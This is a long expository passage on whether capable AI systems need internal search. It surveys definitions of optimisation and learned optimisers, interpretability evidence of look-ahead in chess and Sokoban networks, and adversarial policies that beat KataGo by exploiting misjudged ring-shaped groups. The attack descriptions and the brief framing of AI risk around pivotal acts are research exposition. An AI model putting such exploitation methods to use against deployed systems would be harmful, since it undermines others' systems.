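Ngo had also raised a distinction that might have helped, between comparing complete options and building one step by step. He gave the example of writing a poem line by line while thinking only a few words ahead, which may produce a highly polished poem without any comparison between whole poems. He asked whether this counted as search, and whether a footballer dribbling a ball down the field was searching too, and linked to an essay by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. Yudkowsky did not take up the distinction. He said the danger came from how strong and effective a search was, not from its details.

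Demski's essay, *Selection vs Control* (2019), distinguishes two things people call optimisation. In selection, a process can produce many candidates, score each one and keep the best, as a breeder does with seedlings. In control, a system gets only one run and cannot go back to try another. A guided missile, for example, hits its target by repeatedly measuring how far off it is and adjusting its fins, without comparing flight paths.

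A thermostat is an even simpler controller. It turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, which keeps the room near 20 in both January and April. It therefore passes Yudkowsky's test of getting the same result from different starting conditions. By that test, something inside it must in effect be searching for a warm room, but it contains only two rules and no forecast. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a system uses consequentialist reasoning in Shah's sense. A system can also combine selection and control. The driver with the map selects among routes on paper, without having to drive them, and then controls a van that can take only one.

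*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition to study what happens when training produces a network that does some optimising of its own. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Achieving a result is not enough to make a system an optimiser. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the only optimiser involved is the person who designed the cap.

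Under this definition, consequentialism is a property of the system. The route planner on the phone and the driver with the map both qualify. The cat that uses stored lookups does not, however well it hunts, and neither does the thermostat or the driver with the rulebook. If Shah uses the word in this sense, the claim is testable because it implies that a network that produces high-impact plans should contain a search and something that scores the results.

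The definition is harder to apply to intermediate cases. Wentworth's shopper, who picks a free slot in her calendar before she thinks about stores, never lists complete plans and scores them. It is also unclear how many candidates a system must consider to count as searching, or what makes an objective "explicit" in a network where thousands of numbers may jointly represent it. Anyone looking for an optimiser inside a network has to settle these questions first.

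### A score for goal-directedness

Another approach is to measure behaviour and leave the inside alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that it makes sense to treat something as having goals when doing so helps to predict it. MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. They start from a goal and a set of model agents that pursue it with different degrees of success and otherwise act as randomly as possible. They find the model agent that best predicts the real system's choices. The system's score is how much better that prediction is than guessing with equal odds:

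score = average of [log₂ (probability the model gives to the actual choice) − log₂ (1 / number of options)]

The logarithm to base 2 puts the score in bits. Suppose that a mouse runs left or right equally often and a cat must choose a side:

- A cat that always follows the mouse scores 1 bit, because the best model gives its choice a probability of 1 where a guess gives 1/2.
- A cat that follows the mouse 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits.
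- A cat that always goes left scores 0 for the goal of catching the mouse. It is perfectly predictable, but it goes to the mouse's side only half the time, and no model agent that wants the mouse predicts it better than a coin toss.

The measure thus distinguishes pursuing a goal from merely behaving regularly, unlike Yudkowsky's loose talk of paths through time. MacDermott and colleagues also tested it in a small simulated grid where an agent has to reach a target without stepping off a cliff. The score dropped when they made a competent agent act randomly more often.

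However, the investigator has to choose which goals to test. If "be on the left" is on the list, the cat that always goes left scores a full bit for it. With a long enough list, almost any regular behaviour will look like the pursuit of some goal, which is a mathematical version of Ngo's objection. The measure avoids this problem only if the investigator fixes the list before looking at the results.

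The score also depends only on the system's choices. A cat with good reflexes and a cat that pictures the mouse's path get the same score if they always move to the same side. The score measures roughly what Yudkowsky found in the whole cat. It cannot show whether Hubinger's kind of search is happening inside the cat, or what either cat would do if the mouse were faster.

### What a capable agent must know

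Even if behaviour alone cannot show how a system plans, it might show what the system has to know. In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Richens, Abel, Bellot and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved a theorem of this sort for agents that can meet a wide range of goals with several steps, such as "reach A, then B, then C". They showed that anyone who can watch such an agent's choices for enough different goals can work out how the agent's environment responds to its actions.

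In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the observer wants to know the probability P that a ferry leaves on time. The agent can turn left first and succeed if the ferry is on time in at most 30 of the next 100 crossings, or turn right first and succeed if it is on time in more than 30. A competent agent takes the bet it is more likely to win, so its first turn indicates whether P is probably above or below 0.3. The observer repeats this with thresholds of 40, 50 and so on. If the agent switches from right to left at around 70, P is about 0.7.

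The error in the observer's estimate P̂ has a limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate. A failure rate of 0.1 means that, for every goal up to that length, the agent's chance of success is at least 90% of the best possible chance. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 24 percentage points when n is 11, within 7.5 when n is 101, and within 2.4 when n is 1,001. Richens and colleagues also proved that no similar bound holds for agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals. Such an agent can be perfect at its task even when nobody could recover the probabilities from its choices.

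The theorem makes strong assumptions: the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, the agent sees the current state completely, and it can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Real environments break all of these conditions, and a pivotal act would break the last one deliberately, because it is meant to change the world irreversibly. The agent must also do well on every goal in the class, including unusual ones such as bets about ferries. In simulations, though, Richens and colleagues could often recover a good model from agents that failed badly at some goals.

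Within its assumptions, the result rules out one version of the hope for shallow heuristics, that a system could be good at a wide range of long tasks while its behaviour carried no information about what actions lead to. But the bound tightens smoothly as n grows, with no threshold at which a world model suddenly appears. That fits Ngo's September 2021 argument that to memorise more patterns from the real world, a network has to start inferring some parts of them from others, and so gradually builds a world model. Yudkowsky accepted that memorising and understanding lie on a continuum, but doubted that networks like GPT-3 could keep moving along it until they matched human depth.

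An agent can have a world model without using it to search. A weather forecaster, for example, uses a detailed model of the atmosphere to make predictions, not to choose actions. Search also involves comparing alternatives, which the theorem does not require. The theorem concerns what an observer can reconstruct from an agent's choices, not how the agent makes them. If the depot's rulebook listed the best first turn from every address to every other, a clerk could use it to redraw much of the town's street map, even though the driver would only be looking up one turn at a time.

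A few reusable rules can also cover a great many possible goals, so the number of goals doesn't by itself force an agent to search. A driver who knows how to reach each of 100 places can handle any list of ten stops by taking one stop at a time. The bets about ferries are harder to break up this way, because the right first turn depends on a probability. Even there, a network might have learned during training to go straight from the bet to the turn, as the kitten learned to aim 30 centimetres ahead. To find out whether it compares the alternatives first, researchers would have to examine its internal calculations, as they have begun to do with networks that play games.

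## Game-playing networks with and without search

The strongest programs for Go and chess combine a neural network with search. Engineers can switch off the search and have the same network choose a move directly from the position. Comparing play with and without search shows how much of a program's skill comes from the network's learned judgement and how much comes from working out where each move leads. The comparison is slightly imprecise because a network may do some look-ahead internally, as researchers found in Leela Chess Zero.

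### How the search picks a move

Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006. Earlier chess programs tried every move as far ahead as they could, because a harmless-looking move might hide a deep attack. The new method deliberately left moves out, but Plaat recalls that it played Go much better. It originally evaluated positions by playing random games from them. AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind built in 2017, and its successors use a neural network instead. For any position, the network's policy output gives each legal move a probability, and its value output estimates the chance of winning.

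The search builds a tree of possible futures, one position at a time:

1. It starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest score, Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the move's probability in the policy output, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore.
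2. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it, and the network gives its policy and value for that position.
3. The search adds the new value to the average of every move along the walk, counting a good result for one player as a bad one for the other.
4. After hundreds or thousands of such walks, or visits, the program plays the move it has visited most.

Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 80% and a sacrifice 20%. The positions after the quiet move turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, and those after the sacrifice 0.6. With c = 1, about 55 of the first 100 visits go to the quiet move and 45 to the sacrifice, because the network's initial probabilities still strongly influence the search. After 1,600 visits, the sacrifice has received about 1,300, and the program plays it.

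The visit counts then serve as training data. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the procedure for Leela Chess Zero, which follows the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. The program plays games against itself, searching at every move. The policy output is trained to match each move's share of the visits, and the value output is trained to predict who won. In the example, training would push the network's probability for the sacrifice from 20% towards 81%. The next search would start from that improved probability and produce better training data.

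This is amortised planning in repeated rounds. The dispatcher uses the current rulebook to decide which roads to check on the map, then rewrites the rulebook to match what she found. A policy network trained this way contains heuristics, but they imitate a search.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

According to DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Zero started from random play and later won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version that had beaten a human champion. DeepMind also rated the network with search switched off.

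AlphaGo Zero was far stronger with search than without it. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone had a rating of 3,055. Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points below an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) of the available points. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. Nobody played that many games, and Elo ratings are unreliable over such a large gap.

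The network alone was still a strong player. The World Economic Forum (2017) put the rating of Ke Jie, then the best human player, at about 3,700. AlphaGo's 2015 version, which used search and had beaten the European champion, was rated 3,144, less than 100 points above the network alone. Two years of better training had nearly made up for the lack of search.

### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training and search can replace each other in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, he then varied the size of the search at each move from 1 position to 512.

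For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player could be just as strong with about 15 times less test-time compute (computation spent while playing). A hundredfold increase would therefore reduce the test-time compute needed by a factor of about 15 × 15 = 225. For a network of fixed size, a search of 450 positions per move would shrink to 2. Once the search is down to a single position, more training can't reduce it further.

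Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than in training, since a search has to improve only one move while training has to improve play in every position. But his networks learned from games in which each move came from a 64-position search, so extra training also included much more searching, done before play. The rate at which extra training can replace search during play is therefore mostly evidence about when to search, and much weaker evidence about whether a system could do without search.

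Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might mark when a network discovered a key insight, but found none. Between random and perfect play, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. These results fit the gradual change that Ngo and Shah expected better than they fit a phase shift, but these are small games with simple rules, and a smooth average can hide many small jumps.

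A Hex player with twice the compute of its opponent won about two thirds of the time. The win rate is the same in a toy game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Jones speculated that a Hex player might be a pool of strategies whose size grows with compute, which would be close to a long list of heuristics. He added that the matching win rates might be a coincidence.

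### Chess from Stockfish's evaluations

AlphaZero-style networks are trained to guide a search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess if it was trained to play without search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading search-based chess program, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

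The network scores each legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest score. In blitz games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games that programs keep playing, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

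They also ran a tournament between programs and set each one 10,000 puzzles, in which a player had to find the whole winning sequence.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-weight transformer | no | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | no | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | no | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
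| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | no | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value only | no | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The transformer nearly matched AlphaZero's full search on the puzzles. Memorisation cannot explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. But it finished 412 Elo points behind Stockfish, the engine it was trained to imitate, and Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger network would close the gap. Comparisons between different programs are rough, because the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they take as input. Comparisons of the same program with and without search are cleaner, and search improved both AlphaZero and Leela.

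Some programs described as playing "without search" do search one move deep. They score every legal move and choose the best, but never work out the opponent's replies. Ruoss and colleagues tested smaller networks and found that one that named a move directly solved 65.7% of puzzles, while one that scored moves solved 83.3%. They attributed most of the difference to the amount of training data, since scoring every legal move yields many more examples per position.

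The transformer had trouble finishing games from winning positions. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same score of 100%, whether it was three moves away or five. The network also had no record of its previous moves, so it could start on one winning line, switch to another, and eventually fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by adding a little search. When the network scored its top five moves all above 99%, they checked those moves with Stockfish and, if Stockfish also scored them all above 99%, played Stockfish's top choice among the five.

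This is a small example of what Shah described, a plan that goes off course because nothing forecasts where it leads. Each move was excellent by the network's own score, but together the moves made no progress. If the training data had rated a quick checkmate above a slow one, though, the network might have made progress by following its scores, without any forecast.

### Where the learned judgement breaks

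A high rating measures performance against ordinary opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker.

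In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captured it. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Yet the attacker lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

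KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training games, which worked against the original attacker. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023 beat that attacker in 94.1% of games even without search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against later versions. They also tried two defences of their own: nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a new Go program built on a transformer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings.

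The table gives the attackers' win rates against programs that did different amounts of search at each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman with 64 or more visits. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same work by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | no search | 100% |
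| | 4,096 | 97% |
| | 1 million | 82% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, retrained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer-based program | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped KataGo, but slowly. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost most of its games, though Wang and colleagues played only 50 at that setting. One likely reason is that the search uses the network both to choose which moves to explore and to value the positions it reaches. If the network rates a ring as safe in every position the search reaches, averaging a thousand of those values gives the same wrong answer as one. More search corrects the mistake only when it goes far enough ahead to reach the capture.

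Some of the other attacks seem to work by delaying KataGo's collapse by just enough moves that the network doesn't detect it. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggested this explanation for two of them. In one, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. In the other, the attacker leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. The results support the explanation for the second attack, which won 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. The ring attacks in the table remained much more effective as visits increased, so they probably exploit a deeper error.

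Another commenter, on a post titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, wrote that KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two faults that more training would fix, or it might have a huge number of misjudgements that new attackers could keep finding. Later results fall between the two. Every retrained version lost to a new attacker, but most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues found that human players could barely tell these variations apart and could defend against all of them about equally easily.

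Amateurs know that connected stones live or die together, whatever shape they make, including rings. KataGo seems to have learned something that gives the same answer for the shapes that usually come up, and retraining added corrections for particular kinds of ring. This looks much like the shallow patterns that Yudkowsky described, in a system that plays better than any human. The same thing happened with ladders, which are long forced chases across the board that beginners learn about early. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled them.

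Finding the ring attack took unusual effort. Wang and colleagues used about 14% as much computation as was used to train KataGo, and as far as they knew, nobody had exploited the weakness in years of public play. A plan that meets only ordinary obstacles might therefore succeed despite such weaknesses. A pivotal act would be less likely to succeed if people trying to stop it used their own computers to search for weaknesses.

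### Larger problems than those in training

Go attacks test a network with strange positions on a familiar board. Researchers can also test a network by making the problem bigger. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) did this in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, using standard planning puzzles that included Blocks World, the block-stacking problem Schoppers had used.

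Their system learns in a loop like AlphaZero's. A network estimates how many steps to the goal would remain after each action. The search keeps a list of unexplored actions anywhere in the tree and repeatedly picks the one with the best combination of steps already taken and estimated steps remaining. When the search finds a solution, the network learns from the steps along the way. The improved estimates then guide searches on other puzzles.

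After training on puzzles with fewer than 30 blocks, the network solved puzzles with 488 blocks without any search, by taking the action it rated best at each step. By the rough count of Nᴺ states for N blocks, the training puzzles had at most about 10⁴² states each and the large ones about 10¹³¹². No table could list that many states separately. The network could solve the larger puzzles partly because it applies the same learned functions to every block and every relation between blocks, however many there are. The variables in Schoppers's universal plans likewise let the same rules apply to any number of blocks.

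Other puzzles were harder. In Floortile, another standard planning problem, the loop failed to solve even all the training examples. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes through a maze and can get a box permanently stuck, Aichmüller and colleagues solved new puzzles without search, but they note that no compact policy can be perfect on every Sokoban puzzle. For such problems they recommend using the learned estimates to guide a search. A policy without search can therefore solve puzzles far larger than those it trained on when one simple method works at every size, as in Blocks World, where a program can always put all the blocks on the table and build up from there.

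### Where the heuristics came from

These networks are good evidence that heuristics can achieve a lot. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer plays blitz chess at grandmaster level with almost no search, in positions it has never seen, and chess was once a standard example of a task that needs planning.

But almost all these networks learned from search. AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to match the visit counts from a tree search, and the chess transformer was trained to imitate Stockfish, an engine that searches. They resemble the official in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, who follows regulations that other people thought through. On this reading, the networks show that search results compress well, but they don't show whether good heuristics for planning could arise without search.

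AI systems built from shallow heuristics can sometimes make high-impact plans. Plaat describes a 2013 network that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels without search. Many of those games mainly reward quick reactions, but in 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash reached expert human level at Stratego, a board game of hidden pieces and long-term bluffing, without searching in training or in play. Tseng and colleagues put Stratego's tree of possible games at 10¹⁷⁵ times the size of Go's. DeepNash learned by trial and error, keeping whatever tended to win.

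Both routes to good heuristics require somewhere to practise. A game has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can lose a million games without doing any harm. Nobody has a simulator that good for a plan to change the world, and practising such a plan in the real world could do irreversible damage. Practice on smaller problems would be enough if the large one had the same structure, as it does in Blocks World. It is much harder to say how much a plan on the scale of a pivotal act has in common with anything people can safely rehearse.

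Developers also have a reason to keep search even where heuristics do well. Leela's value network is a very strong player without search, but it is rated 440 Elo points below the full program and should score only about 7% against it. In any contest where both sides have good heuristics, the side that also searches has a large advantage.

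## Look-ahead found inside game-playing networks

Leela Chess Zero's network plays strong chess even without tree search. It might do this purely by recognising features of the position, or some of its layers might work out what would happen after a move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn to favour forks from how they look on the board, without representing the capture that follows. The moves alone would not show whether a network had looked ahead.

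### Three ways to look inside

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers. It keeps a separate list of 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates all the lists. Each layer has 24 components called attention heads, which carry information from one square's list to another's. The network computes the probability of a move from the final lists for the squares where the piece starts and lands. This suggests looking for signs of a future move in the lists for the squares it involves.

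Researchers have used three methods:

- Probing means training a small classifier, the probe, to predict some fact from the activations, such as a move the player will make later. If the probe succeeds, the information is there in a form that is easy to read. Researchers also train the same probe on a network with random weights, in case the probe is working out the answer by itself.
- Activation patching uses two versions of a position that differ in one detail and have different best moves. Researchers run the network on the original, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the output changes a lot, that square held something the network needed at that point.
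- Ablation means setting part of the calculation to zero and measuring the damage.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Patching and ablation test whether the network uses it, but interfering with a part of the network can also hurt its play because the network needs that part for something else. Researchers therefore check that interfering with other parts does less harm.

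They measure the harm in log odds. A move with probability p has log odds of ln(p / (1 − p)). A fall of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%, or one of 90% to 67%.

### Look-ahead in chess

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which rules of thumb were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and discarded those that a smaller version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 remained. Each has a single winning move, a best reply by the opponent, and at least one follow-up move by the player. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

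The square where the follow-up move lands, h4 in this example, was unusually important for the choice of the first move. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the effects of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move. The most influential of these 61 squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

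One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up square back to the first move's square. A head has a weight for every pair of squares, 64 × 64 = 4,096 in all. Setting just this pair's weight to zero reduced the log odds far more than setting the other 4,095 to zero, and by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. Blocking the information these heads carried away from the follow-up square reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles, which suggests that they help work out what a piece would do after landing.

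A probe also predicted the follow-up move's landing square correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network. Together, the tests are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead, in the sense that it represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. However, Jenner and colleagues chose unusually difficult positions, so their results do not show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The two squares were the same in 83% of the selected puzzles, but in only 47% of the original ones.

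### Puzzles solved and then lost

Sandmann and colleagues tested which moves the same network would play if it stopped early. They switched off the later layers and passed the intermediate activations to the part of the network that outputs moves. With the layers numbered from 0 to 14, the resulting player had an Elo rating of 609 after layer 0, 1,117 after layer 11 and 2,268 after layer 14.

In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3. White's h-pawn takes it, and Black's rook gives checkmate on h6. Before the first layer, the network gives the highest probabilities to weak queen moves. After layer 0, captures have the highest probabilities. By layer 9, about half the probability is on a queen check that loses the queen. After layer 12, 52% is on moving the rook to h6 at once, the mating move played too early. The knight sacrifice gets most of the probability only at the end,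 when it reaches 88%. The order resembles a series of increasingly sophisticated rules of thumb.

Often, though, the network finds the right move but doesn't choose it. Using the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved and 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, which an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong. In the forgotten puzzle below, Black can force checkmate in two moves by first capturing on f1 with the queen. The table gives the probability of that move and of two losing alternatives.

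| Stage | Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | Queen takes h2 (loses) | Queen retreats to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| After layer 0 | 46% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| After layer 5 | 66% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| After layer 11 | 60% | 23% | 0.1% |
| After layer 12 | 88% | 3% | 0.1% |
| After layer 13 | 31% | 3% | 2% |
| Final output | 6% | 0.2% | 37% |

The winning move, the capture on f1, already leads after layer 0, but probably not because of look-ahead. The captures on f1 and h2 both give check, so a simple preference for captures and checks would raise the probability of both. Their probabilities diverge sharply at layer 12, which contains the head that carries information back from the follow-up square. Setting that head's one crucial weight to zero reduces the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead does contribute to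 it. The last two layers then shift probability to quiet moves. Yet when the network is run on the position after the capture on f1, its value output gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning, compared with 0.3% after the retreat to c8.

The other forgotten puzzles show a similar pattern. The follow-up move's landing square mattered in the middle and late layers, as in solved puzzles, and a probe could identify it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead.

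Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. They scored moves using hand-written terms from an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety. The moves favoured by later layers scored better on safety and worse on aggression. They then calculated changes to the activations that would weaken this preference and applied them while the network ran. In layer 13, a change that reduced the weight on the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random changes of a similar kind recovered far fewer.

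Some of that 71.7% may have little to do with look-ahead. Winning moves in chess puzzles are often sacrifices, so making a network play more boldly should help it even where it has calculated nothing. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Overall, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. The ablations are more direct evidence. Sandmann and colleagues took the forgotten puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Setting the one crucial weight to zero knocked that move out of first place in 30% of them. In the other 70%, different routes through the network, or plain heuristics, were enough to keep it first.

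The training objective would not have rewarded these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training data, and the search gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. More probably, caution helps in most of the games Leela learned from, and the network applies it too widely. The last layer, which does most of the overriding, also adds about 600 Elo points to the network's general play.

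### Plans laid out on a Sokoban board

Leela learned from the results of a tree search, so its internal look-ahead might be a compressed copy of that search. This complication doesn't arise with a network that Arthur Guez and colleagues trained in 2019 to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network learned by trial and error (model-free reinforcement learning) and was not given a model of the game's rules or a search to imitate. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each action.

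The trained network behaved as if it were planning, and it rivalled programs that search with an explicit model. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's success rate rose by 4.7% when it processed the opening position ten times before moving. Good heuristics that take a while to settle might produce the same effect, so researchers again examined its internal workings.

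In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this kind and probed it for two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes predicted these facts far better than probes given only the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

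The arrows also changed while the network ran. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at once. In some levels, a short but impossible route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it. In others, a box's route switched to a different target.

To test whether these plans controlled the player, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the player normally took, and a long one. They edited the activations so that the short route's squares were marked "never" and the start of the long route was marked with an arrow. With edits to the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Edits based on random probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

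Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of how a network of this kind builds its routes. Each of its three layers has 32 grids of numbers, called channels, that match the squares of the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Other channels represent up, down and left in the same way, and another set represents the player's moves. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold parts of routes. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%.

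The network lengthens the routes using kernels, small blocks of weights that it applies to every square and its neighbours. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a straight corridor and its target is square 6, so the player has to push it right on each of squares 1 to 5. The network first marks "right" on square 1, because the box is there, and on square 5, because it is next to the target. In the first round, the kernels copy these marks to squares 2 and 4. In the second, they copy them to square 3, where the two halves meet. Extending the route from only one end would have taken four rounds.

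Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along a route and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can grow. Kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so routes tend to turn only when they cannot go straight. Where two routes conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

Extra thinking time gives the network more rounds in which to do this. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, giving the network 15 more passes through its layers, the arrows steadily got better at predicting what the player would later do. During training, the network began to benefit from such pauses at about the same time as the arrows became readable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network makes its own pauses by moving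 the player in circles at the start of a level, a behavior that nobody designed but that training rewarded.

### How far ahead, and how many options

Researchers have found only short look-ahead in chess networks. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on Leela to longer puzzles. Counting both players' moves, Cruz found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move in most types of puzzle and faint signs of look-ahead to the seventh, which is the player's fourth move. The strength of the effect depended on which moves landed on the same square. The head in layer 12 responded to the same patterns of squares whether they came early or late in the sequence, so it does not seem to have a separate rule for each distance.

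The Sokoban network's plans reach about 50 steps ahead. This is hard to compare with Leela's look-ahead in chess, because many Sokoban steps continue along a corridor, while a chess opponent can interfere after every move. The Sokoban network can also keep working on a plan from one step to the next, whereas Leela's network has only 15 layers for each position. This fits Ivan Vendrov's point that a fixed amount of computation limits internal search.

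A Sokoban network can plan further than its training required. Taufeeque and colleagues had trained theirs on 10 × 10 boards, where routes are short. In their 2025 work, they multiplied the route-lengthening kernels by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level. This result is easier to explain if the network had learned a way to construct routes than if it had memorised them.

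Search also requires comparing alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that the network compares both lines, since this effect would not be expected if it followed only one. But Cruz says he cannot tell whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

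The evidence for comparison is clearer in Sokoban, where researchers can watch the network replace one route with another and find weights that help it do so. But the network seems to compare partial routes as it builds them. This is closer to John Wentworth's shopper, who rules out options one constraint at a time, than to the driver who estimates the arrival time for three complete routes. It is therefore unclear whether the network meets the stricter definition of an optimiser, which also requires an explicit objective.

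### Whether the machinery would serve another goal

Wentworth's general-purpose search would use the same method to pursue any new goal it was given. Bush and colleagues found that the Sokoban network could form plans in levels with more boxes and targets than it had trained on, and in levels where walls appeared or vanished partway through. Their edits also made it follow routes it would not have chosen. But in all these cases the aim was still to get boxes onto targets, so they don't show that the network can pursue a new goal.

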